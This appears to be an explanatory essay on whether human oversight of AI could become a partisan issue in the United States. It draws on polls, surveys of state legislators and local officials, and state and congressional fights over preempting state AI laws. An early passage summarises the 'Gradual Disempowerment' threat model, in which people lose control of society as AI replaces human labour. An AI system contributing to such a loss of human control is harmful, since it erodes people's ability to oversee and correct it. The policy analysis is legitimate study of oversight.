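# Whether human oversight of AI could become a partisan issue

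## What it would mean for AI oversight to divide voters by party

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the laws, reviews and powers that let people check, limit or stop AI systems and the companies that build them. Safety rules require developers to test their systems and report accidents. Pre-release review lets a government office or an outside examiner study a new model before the public can use it. Limits on military use reserve certain decisions, especially the decision to kill, for a human commander. The most drastic form of oversight is the power to shut a system down, which an engineer, a regulator or a court may hold.

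Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that about 8 in 10 U.S. adults told pollsters it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that people in both parties shared this worry. Such agreement does not always last. Oversight could become a partisan-coded issue, meaning that a person's stance on it signals their party. Voters might then accept weaker oversight if their own party weakened it.

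A slow loss of oversight may be as dangerous as a sudden one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. In its account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today both because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems run on human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without coercion, so it has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, a state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less. A firm that insists on close human supervision loses business to rivals that hand decisions over to AI, and companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. Each move may look sensible to the person who makes it.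 This argument rests on incentives, and it has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But if the argument is even partly right, people will depend more on voting to keep control as their labour matters less, and voting protects oversight only if voters turn against officials who give it away.

### The American setting

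The Democratic and Republican parties hold nearly all elected offices in the United States. President Donald Trump is a Republican, but the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). For the next two years, a federal AI law will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Even before the election, lawmakers faced growing pressure to act on the risks of AI but had little common ground on what to do, according to *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026).

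Several states have regulated AI while Congress argued, which makes preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law or action on the same subject, important. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes one example, a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026. The White House has other ways to put pressure on states. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them.

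Whether federal preemption of state AI laws weakens oversight depends on what replaces them. Oversight would grow if Congress replaced fifty weak laws with one strong one, but shrink if it struck down the state laws and put nothing in their place, as the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 threatened to do. A party's support for preemption is therefore not enough to show that it is weakening oversight.

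### The argument in steps

The worry about party politics runs as follows:

1. The two parties take opposed stands on AI oversight.
2. Voters adopt the stand of their own party.
3. The stand becomes part of what it means to be a Democrat or a Republican.
4. Voters forgive their own side for weakening oversight.

Each step depends on the one before it and could fail even if the earlier steps happen. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 percent chance of happening once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four happening would be about 24 percent.

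The parties may not take opposing stands on AI oversight, because new issues begin without a party label, as climate change did. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, attributes early cooperation on AI partly to the absence of party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leader stands that voters may adopt as their own view. Cues tend to appear when politicians connect a new issue to an existing dispute. A bill on AI in policing can bring in the wider dispute over criminal justice, while a bill on AI in disaster planning may not raise any existing dispute. Disagreements within each party can also keep the two parties from taking opposing stands. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that centrist and progressive Democrats in New York had not yet agreed on how long the state should halt new data centres, the large computing sites on which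 AI runs. On the right, activists from the Tea Party movement, a conservative revolt that began in 2009, had fallen out with Trump's circle over data centres.

If party leaders divide over AI oversight, voters may not follow. Some probably will, because few people have time to study how AI models are tested, and adopting a party's position is easier. Voters also influence leaders. Chris Barron, the spokesman for Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against data centres, told Axios he was confident that Trump would come to understand what his base wants. If Barron is right, Trump will move towards his voters. A survey that finds leaders and voters in agreement can't show which group influenced the other, so researchers run party-cue experiments, in which they tell some randomly chosen people where a party stands and leave the others uninformed.

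A voter may also share their party's view of AI without attaching any importance to it. For the view to become part of the voter's identity, it has to connect with affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters as people, apart from disagreement on policy. This is usually measured with a "feeling thermometer", on which survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Polarization is the score for one's own party minus the score for the other. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average difference rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016. It rose because people felt colder towards the other party, not because they felt warmer towards their own. A new issue could become attached to this hostility, though most issues never do.

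The last step, forgiveness, is based on a finding about support for democracy. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) had 1,691 Americans choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. Such a position reduced a candidate's vote share by 11.7 percentage points on average, but only about 13 percent of respondents would vote for the other party's candidate because their own party's candidate held one. Democrats and Republicans were about equally lenient towards their own side.

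It is uncertain whether this carries over to AI. Most of Graham and Svolik's respondents could recognize an undemocratic act, but a cut in the testing required before a model's release is harder to recognize, so voters may accept it without consciously excusing it. On the other hand, policy weighed heavily in respondents' choices, and keeping AI under human control is a policy that most voters say they want. Scholars also disagree about whether dislike of the other party weakens people's commitment to democratic norms; *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America* describes views ranging from alarm to outright doubt.

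The argument about forgiveness concerns voters who want strict AI oversight, see their own party loosen it, and vote for the party anyway. It doesn't cover voters who agree with their party's position. Representative Tom McClintock, a California Republican, wrote of AI that "the less government is involved in this, the better," and a voter who backs him and shares that opinion has nothing to forgive. The argument applies equally to Democrats who would excuse in a Democratic president what they condemned in Trump.

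### Four signs of a party issue

How far an issue has travelled along this road shows in four ways.

The simplest form of division is a partisan gap in opinion, the difference between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who give the same survey answer. In a Harris Poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, against 35 percent of Democrats, a gap of 9 points. The level of support in each party matters as much as the gap. If 85 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans want a law requiring review of AI before release, the gap is 20 points, but majorities in both parties want the law. If the figures are 60 and 40 percent, the gap is still 20 points, but most Democrats want the law and most Republicans do not.

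Opposed stands by party leaders are a separate matter, and the evidence for them is stronger. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, published in June 2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their bills and public statements. She classed nearly 70 percent of the Republicans as generally positive towards AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats as generally critical. Mathur calls her method subjective, and she moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after writing to members to check her sorting. Members can also be positive towards AI without opposing oversight, and none of the Republicans she talked to wanted to do away with regulation entirely. Trump's position is more extreme than that of most of his party. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, summed up his attitude in September as "all gas, no brakes". The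 clearest evidence of opposed stands on oversight would be the two parties' leaders taking different sides on a particular rule.

Opinion can also move with party cues or with who holds power. Americans see conditions in the country as better when their own party governs, a pattern that Warner treats as well documented in *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions*. Trust in AI regulators could work the same way, rising among Republicans and falling among Democrats when a Republican becomes president, even if the regulators do nothing differently. A single survey can't show this, so researchers would need to run an experiment or ask the same question before and after a change of president. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring people in his own party. That is plausible, but the Harris figures are at most a hint of it, because respondents were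 recalling how their own views had changed.

The last sign is that people use someone's stance on AI to judge them as friend or opponent. Something similar has happened to Humans First. The group calls itself "America First" and its leaders have long backed Trump, yet conservative outlets disavowed it and critics accused it of being a front aligned with the left. Its stance on data centres seems to have raised doubts about which side it was on. That is one episode among activists, who care about politics far more than most people do. To test for the same habit in the wider public, researchers could borrow a design that Iyengar and colleagues describe, in which people chose between two similar high-school students for a scholarship. About 80 percent of both Democrats and Republicans picked the student from their own party. If researchers replaced each student's party with an opinion on AI,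 the choices would show whether people had begun to treat that opinion like a party label.

Issue ownership, voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other, often comes up alongside these signs but is different from them. Republicans have long owned taxes. Egan's *Partisan Priorities* describes how conservatives blamed George H. W. Bush's 1992 defeat on the tax bill he had accepted as president; for the next twenty years no Republican in Congress voted for a broad tax increase, and voters noticed. A party can own an issue on which everyone wants the same result, such as low crime, so ownership alone does not make an issue partisan-coded.

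So far neither party owns AI as an issue. In April 2026 Fox News (2026) found that 51 percent of voters favored the Democrats on AI and 46 percent the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in September. Two weeks later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), independents sided with the Democrats on AI. In an October poll covered by Ortutay and Sanders, few people thought either party had an advantage. Independents' views matter most here because Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022) found that telling people which party owns an issue makes a difference only to independents, since partisans already think their own party is more competent. Consistent with this, 84 percent of Republicans in the Fox News survey chose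 their own party on AI.

### How one sign appears without the others

Leaders can divide by party while their voters agree, which is roughly what has happened with data centres. Members of Congress had largely split by party on AI when NOTUS counted them, but most voters in both parties opposed having a data centre built near them.

A partisan gap can also form without any action by the parties. Younger voters lean Democratic, and in the Harris Poll 42 percent of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expected AI to harm jobs and wages for people like them, compared with 33 percent of millennials, the next-youngest group. Some of the difference between Democrats and Republicans may therefore reflect age. But the relationship with age isn't simple, because Generation X (39 percent) and baby boomers (37 percent) were also more worried than millennials.

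Iyengar and colleagues note that in some settings affective polarization, or hostility between supporters of different parties, grows while disagreement on policy shrinks. Democrats and Republicans could therefore want the same AI law and still distrust anyone from the other party who proposed it.

A partisan divide is easiest to miss when trust depends on which party holds power. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans trust federal AI regulators under a Democratic president, and the figures reverse under a Republican one. A survey under either president would show a 20-point gap, but averaging the two surveys would put both parties at 60 percent and show no gap.

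## State legislators and the first AI laws

State legislators began voting on AI before either national party had a settled position on it. They considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Their opinions and votes from those years are an early record of how the parties behaved when legislators had little guidance from their party. Jacobson and colleagues studied this period by surveying legislators and doing case studies of laws that had passed.

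### Agreement on the risks, disagreement on the rules

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators an invitation to a short online survey, which staff could answer for their legislator. They heard back from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators.

The parties mostly agreed on broad questions. Almost everyone (96 percent) wanted AI to be carefully managed, and 65 percent thought it was better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans chose the one calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

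Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about what government should do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans wanted government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8 percent wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of building government expertise in AI, which any serious review of AI models would need.

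Sixty-five percent of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. For police use of AI, the figures were 51 and 18 percent, but the parties barely differed on self-driving cars. These answers are an imperfect guide to support for oversight, because respondents could say the benefits were greater and still call for careful management or regulation.

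With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, chance could produce a gap of up to roughly 18 points between two parties that agreed. The gaps on weapons, policing and formal regulation are much larger than that. But the small sample also weakens the evidence of agreement, since a real gap of 10 points could easily have been missed.

Self-selection is a bigger problem. Legislators who answered an email about AI were probably more interested in it than the 98 percent who didn't, and perhaps keener to regulate. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole in sex and years in office, but respondents could still have had unusual views on AI. So the 65 percent who wanted to start regulating is a poor estimate for all legislators. The survey is better evidence that, among politicians willing to answer, party mattered far more on some AI questions than on others.

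### What set off party fights

Votes on real bills are a useful check on the survey. States enacted 19 AI measures from 2019 to 2022, most of which promoted AI, set up studies of it or built up the state's capacity to deal with it. Six imposed rules. Jacobson and colleagues examined five of these, treating two Illinois laws as a single case, and looked for four possible "partisan triggers":

- how advocates define the problem
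- which policy tool they propose
- which interest groups take part
- which policy area, with its committees and habitual disputes, the bill ends up in

Idaho's 2019 law shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. It covers pretrial risk assessment tools, algorithms that help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, and Senator Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democrat, introduced the bill. KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* described it as protection against unfair labelling by a computer. The original text required proof that the tools were free of bias. One representative said there was no racial bias to fix. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys called the danger theoretical and said the existing bail system was the real injustice.

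Chaney then emphasized transparency, arguing that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor. Legislators dropped the requirement to prove that a tool was unbiased. The final law makes the data and records behind each tool public and stops companies from withholding them as trade secrets, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The Idaho Legislature recorded votes of 66–2 in the House and 33–0 in the Senate, then a final House vote of 60–0.

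Supporters of Idaho's House Bill 118, on pretrial risk assessment algorithms, had different reasons for backing it. ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) supported the bill because of racial bias in the tools. Haunschild's *House Bill 118* (2019), written for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group, rated it positively on government transparency.

In Illinois, a 2019 law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. It went through its House committee without debate, and a Republican representative praised it as a "personal protection bill." Two years later, legislators considered an amendment that would add a reporting requirement for employers that rely solely on AI to choose who gets an in-person interview. According to Plural Policy's *Video Interview Demographic* (2021), these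 employers would have to send demographic data to a state department, which would look for signs of racial bias. The amendment passed. Another Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water," but a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, and critics called the reporting a burden on small businesses.

The choice of tool may not explain the whole change, because the amendment also shifted the debate from privacy and consent in 2019 to race in 2021.

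Interest groups divided most sharply in Colorado, where the legislature took up a bill in 2021 on insurers' use of algorithms and outside data. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed 41–23 in the House and 21–14 in the Senate, which Jacobson and colleagues describe as a party-line vote.

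A year later the same legislature debated facial recognition, the use of AI to identify people from images of their faces. This time six academics took part, all in favour of restrictions. The only two witnesses against the bill came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The police chiefs' association supported a pause on new purchases until rules were in place. Every Democratic senator and about half of the Republicans voted for the final version, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022). Still, the bill had 33 Democratic sponsors and only 3 Republican ones.

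The academics may have persuaded some Republicans. In the survey, legislators from both parties ranked academics second, on average, among the groups to hear from about AI's ethical and social implications. But Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and in 2022 the businesses that had fought the insurance bill had no reason to appear.

The two Colorado bills also covered different policy areas. Insurance regulation and policing have both long divided the parties, but the facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police. The Denver Gazette's *State Senate approves restricting facial recognition technology in Colorado* (2022) reported that the bill, as first passed by the Senate, banned the technology in public schools until 2025. Jacobson and colleagues think this mix of schools and policing helped keep the debate from becoming another argument about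 crime.

### Choosing where an AI bill belongs

Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping." A policy subsystem is the network of officials, interest groups and familiar arguments around a subject such as education or criminal justice. AI touches many subjects, so advocates have some freedom to choose which network handles a bill. They may do this within the same legislature by changing what the bill seems to be about. The better-known "venue shopping" means choosing which institution handles a dispute, such as a court instead of a legislature.

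The debate over Idaho's risk assessment bill moved beyond bail when a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The example interested some who had opposed the bill, because it suggested a wider problem with how government uses AI. Chaney also raised a broader concern when he warned about a culture that was growing numb to technology.

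Legislators can win votes for a bill by changing it, but the changes may remove part of what advocates wanted. Idaho's law, for example, lets the public inspect a risk assessment tool but doesn't require anyone to prove that the tool is fair.

It is hard to tell which trigger mattered most, because the two Colorado bills differed in their subject, witnesses and remedies. Jacobson and colleagues describe the insurance law as self-testing and self-reporting without enforcement, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) describes a stricter law that prohibits unfair discrimination and allows the insurance commissioner to investigate how insurers use outside data and algorithms. Republicans may have objected to that burden regardless of what the witnesses said.

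An older disagreement over regulating private business explains much of the pattern. The Idaho law and Colorado's facial recognition law mainly restricted government's own use of AI, and both attracted many Republican votes. Colorado's insurance law and the 2021 Illinois amendment imposed duties on private businesses and drew Republican opposition. The 2019 Illinois law also applied to businesses but required very little of them. If this reading is right, mandatory testing for the companies that build the most capable AI models would be closer to the insurance law than to Idaho's, and early agreement on government algorithms would be a weak guide to how legislators would vote on it.

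The choice of cases is also biased, because Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, which leaves out any bill that died in a party fight. They acknowledge this limit. The cases can show how legislators reached agreement, but not how often.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of city, county and township officials show change over time more clearly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 officials in April and May 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to wide public attention. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew random samples from its lists for places with more than 1,000 residents. As with the legislators, the results include only people who were willing to answer.

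In 2022, 75 percent of the Democrats and 43 percent of the Republicans supported government regulation of AI. A year later, the figures were 84 and 68 percent, and the partisan gap had halved from 32 points to 16. With nearly 300 Republicans in each survey, the 25-point rise in their support is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two surveys sampled different people, so they do not show whether individual officials changed their minds. Hatz and colleagues also caution that events other than ChatGPT's release may have contributed.

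Hatz and colleagues used a regression to estimate how support varied with party while holding other factors steady. The party coefficient was −0.363 for regulation in general and −0.307 for rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The minus signs mean that support fell from Democrats to independents and again from independents to Republicans. Each coefficient covers one of those two steps, so the full difference between Democrats and Republicans is twice as large, about −0.73 and −0.61. These figures are not percentage points. In 2022, before the Republican shift, party already mattered almost as much for safety rules as for regulation in general.

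Local officials differ from politicians in Washington, which limits how widely these findings apply. In CivicPulse's *Polarization in America* (2025), 89 percent of local officials were concerned about the harm polarization does nationally, but far fewer saw the same problem in their own communities. A township official may be able to support AI rules without anyone seeing it as partisan.

### Shared views or missing cues

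Both surveys date from an early period. The second survey of local officials ended four months before President Joe Biden, a Democrat, issued his executive order on AI in October 2023. Republican officials had therefore moved towards regulation before the most visible Democratic action on AI gave them a partisan reason to oppose it.

Some of the agreement seems to have come from shared views. Jacobson and colleagues looked for the main patterns in the answers of 91 respondents who completed a set of 12 questions. The largest, which explained 54 percent of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and support for regulation, and had little to do with party. Republicans in Idaho and Colorado also accepted real restrictions on government, which suggests that their support was more than politeness towards a vague idea.

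Other agreement was probably shallower. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus," in which both parties vote for a light rule but hope it will lead to different things. Democrats may accept a notice requirement as a first step towards stricter law, while Republicans may accept it because it signals that the technology is acceptable and helps prevent stricter law. A Democratic representative in Illinois raised this danger, arguing that notice alone could give employers cover to use AI without dealing with discrimination.

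The lack of cues from national party leaders probably mattered most for strong rules. Legislators in the survey already disagreed about formal regulation without those cues, but few bills forced them to act on the disagreement. Bipartisan sponsorship of early AI bills in Congress and the passage of a broader AI law in Colorado, which the state later delayed, may not reflect shared views either. A better test is whether politicians keep supporting a demanding rule after their own party's leaders oppose it, but neither survey followed the same people long enough to find out.

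## The fight over federal power to override state AI laws

In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and Trump praised a compromise version of the plan. The plan failed because a few Republicans sided with the Democrats. Congress has argued about overriding state AI laws ever since, and the debate is a good record of how national politicians behave once party leaders have taken a position on an AI question.

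### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Stanford researchers had counted 131 AI regulations enacted by 43 states since 2016, according to CalMatters, a California news site. In California alone, the moratorium threatened 20 laws and 30 pending proposals.

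Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about policy and not the budget out of such bills, and a plain ban on state laws might have broken it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained that states would have to comply with the moratorium to get money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which extends internet access. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington.

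It was unclear how much money a state would lose by refusing. CalMatters said the condition covered $500 million in new funding. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording put $42 billion at risk, roughly the whole programme. If Cantwell was right, few states could have afforded to keep enforcing their AI laws.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium from the start. At the end of June she reached a deal with Cruz that cut it to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's image and likeness. But the deal would also have stopped states from burdening the use of AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that this restriction could lead to a mass of lawsuits. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium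 as compromise falls through* that Blackburn withdrew from the deal in less than 24 hours. She then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the whole provision.

On 1 July 2025, during a 27-hour voting session, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt their amendment. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. The Senate then narrowly passed the rest of the bill, and Trump signed it three days later.

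### Why opponents wanted to keep state laws

Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the committee, lists as opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it. These groups agree on little else, and they opposed the moratorium for different reasons.

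Some objected on grounds of federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. After the vote, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now." Governors and state legislators were also defending their own authority, whatever they thought of AI.

Blackburn made a different argument. She told the Senate that "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," and listed privacy and AI bills that Congress had failed to pass while states acted. One was the No Fakes Act, which would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness. That protection matters a great deal to musicians, including those in Nashville, in Blackburn's home state of Tennessee. Her other main concern was children's safety.

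In March 2026 Blackburn released her own draft law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would create a single federal rulebook. According to AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026), conservative leaders, child protection groups and advocates for creative workers endorsed it. She seems to have objected to giving up state protections before Congress had replaced them, rather than to national rules themselves.

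The two sides were closest in their distrust of large technology companies. "This is how you take on big tech!" wrote Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas. Cantwell called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies." Some Republicans also worried about jobs and about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of real people.

Most of these objections had little to do with testing the most capable AI models or with the power to shut one down. A senator could vote to save a state's deepfake law and still oppose mandatory safety tests for AI companies. The moratorium's defeat therefore shows wide support for letting states regulate AI, but it is weaker evidence of support for strict oversight of the companies that build the most capable models.

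### How to read the 99–1 vote

The count also exaggerates how much senators agreed. Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats and the two independents who usually vote with them held 47. Andrews reported that four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had openly opposed the provision from the start. If all four joined those 47, the amendment would have 51 votes, just enough to pass. Without Blackburn, it would fail on a 50–50 tie. Her deal with Cruz could therefore have saved the moratorium, which was probably lost once she abandoned the deal.

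After that, senators who voted to keep the provision would have gained nothing and gone on record against popular state laws. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. He told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and Cruz partly blamed "outside interests" for its failure. That October, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that he was still pressing for federal rules to prevent what he considered a chaotic patchwork of state laws. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also promised to keep working for preemption.

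Of the 52 Republicans who voted to strike the moratorium, only a handful had clearly been willing to defy their leaders while the result was in doubt. Others may have privately disliked it, but their votes look the same as those of senators who, like Cruz, had supported it and lost.

The Democrats' unity is also easy to overrate. They opposed the entire tax and spending bill, so none of them had to break with their party to oppose the moratorium. The House vote makes support for the moratorium look stronger than it was, because representatives had to accept or reject the whole bill. Greene voted for the bill in May, then said she would not support the final version if it still included the moratorium.

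### The defence bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, looking for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump called for one federal standard in place of fifty state ones. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. The defence bill that Congress passed did include provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

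Preemption also divided the parties on children's online safety, even though both wanted to protect children. The same roundup reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills, many of the narrower ones with support from both parties. The parties disagreed over preemption and enforcement in two broader bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and COPPA 2.0, an update to the children's privacy law.

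Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so his executive order of 11 December 2025 gave instructions to federal agencies instead:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that they unlawfully regulate commerce between states.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of state AI laws that it considered "onerous."
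- Commerce was also to withhold some of the $42.5 billion in BEAD funding from states with such laws, much as Cruz had proposed.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was to issue a policy statement on AI.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules except in some areas, including child safety. That exception addressed one of the main objections to the moratorium.

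The order has achieved little of what its supporters wanted. In June 2026 Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* described the administration's push as stalled in the courts. The push had also met opposition from Democrats and some Republicans in Trump's MAGA movement. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reported that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than ever. The order gave the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission until 11 March 2026 to publish their documents. Days before that deadline, The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reported that legislatures in Utah, Florida, Oregon and Washington were still pushing major AI bills towards passage. Utah and Florida have Republican legislatures.

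A count of bills can miss subtler effects, though. A legislator who fears a federal lawsuit may introduce a weaker bill, which would still add one to the total.

### Offering federal rules in exchange

The executive order couldn't give companies a settled national rule, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress. In 2026 they began to offer stronger federal oversight in exchange for preemption.

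Events had made this easier. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a marked change in how Trump administration officials talked about AI after the AI company Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. The model had unprecedented abilities in hacking and other cyber operations. Until then, Bullock writes, the White House had mostly dismissed such national security risks and focused on preempting state safety laws. By June it had set up a framework for reviewing models before release.

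On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and impose federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to publish frameworks for their frontier models, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that they would face audits twice a year. The draft would also permanently establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

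House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected too. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override several state laws, including three aimed at frontier developers. Brendan Steinhauser, head of a safety group called the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but not its preemption. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said in a story carried by ArcaMax. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but worse than nothing as written because it overrode too much state law. He wanted Congress to narrow the preemption and pass the rest.

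Obernolte and Trahan partly took that course on 23 July, when they introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The preemption was narrower than in June, but the bill would still have overridden frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

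In September, John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was negotiating a similar exchange with Cruz and with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized Reuters' reporting on the talks. Under the proposal, developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The proposal would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

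Fourteen months earlier, Cruz had tried to suspend state laws with no federal safety rules to replace them. Now he was negotiating over a power to keep an AI model off the market. Either he had begun to take the risks more seriously or he had concluded that he could not get preemption without conceding something in return. Either way, a leading Republican opponent of state regulation was prepared to discuss strong federal oversight.

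Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A month later, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, wrote that the negotiators were a long way from a deal. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, eleven AI bills got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

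### The case for one national rulebook

Supporters of preemption have better arguments than the ten-year moratorium might suggest. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, set out several in a draft statute. He argues that a growing collection of state and local rules on how developers design, train and release models burdens interstate commerce, discourages innovation, and hurts start-ups and open-source projects, which have fewer lawyers than large companies like Google.

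Ball argues that if states require different tests and reports, a company's safety staff may spend their time on each state's paperwork instead of looking for dangers. He would let the federal government set the rules for developers but leave states in charge of how people and businesses use AI. States would also keep their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights, contracts and crime. Most of the state laws that Blackburn and the governors wanted to protect concern uses of AI, so many could survive under this division.

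Another argument for overriding state laws is democratic. A developer usually trains one model and sells access to it across the country. If a California law changes how that model is built, people in Texas get the changed model too, though they have no vote in California. Congress is the only legislature that represents everyone affected.

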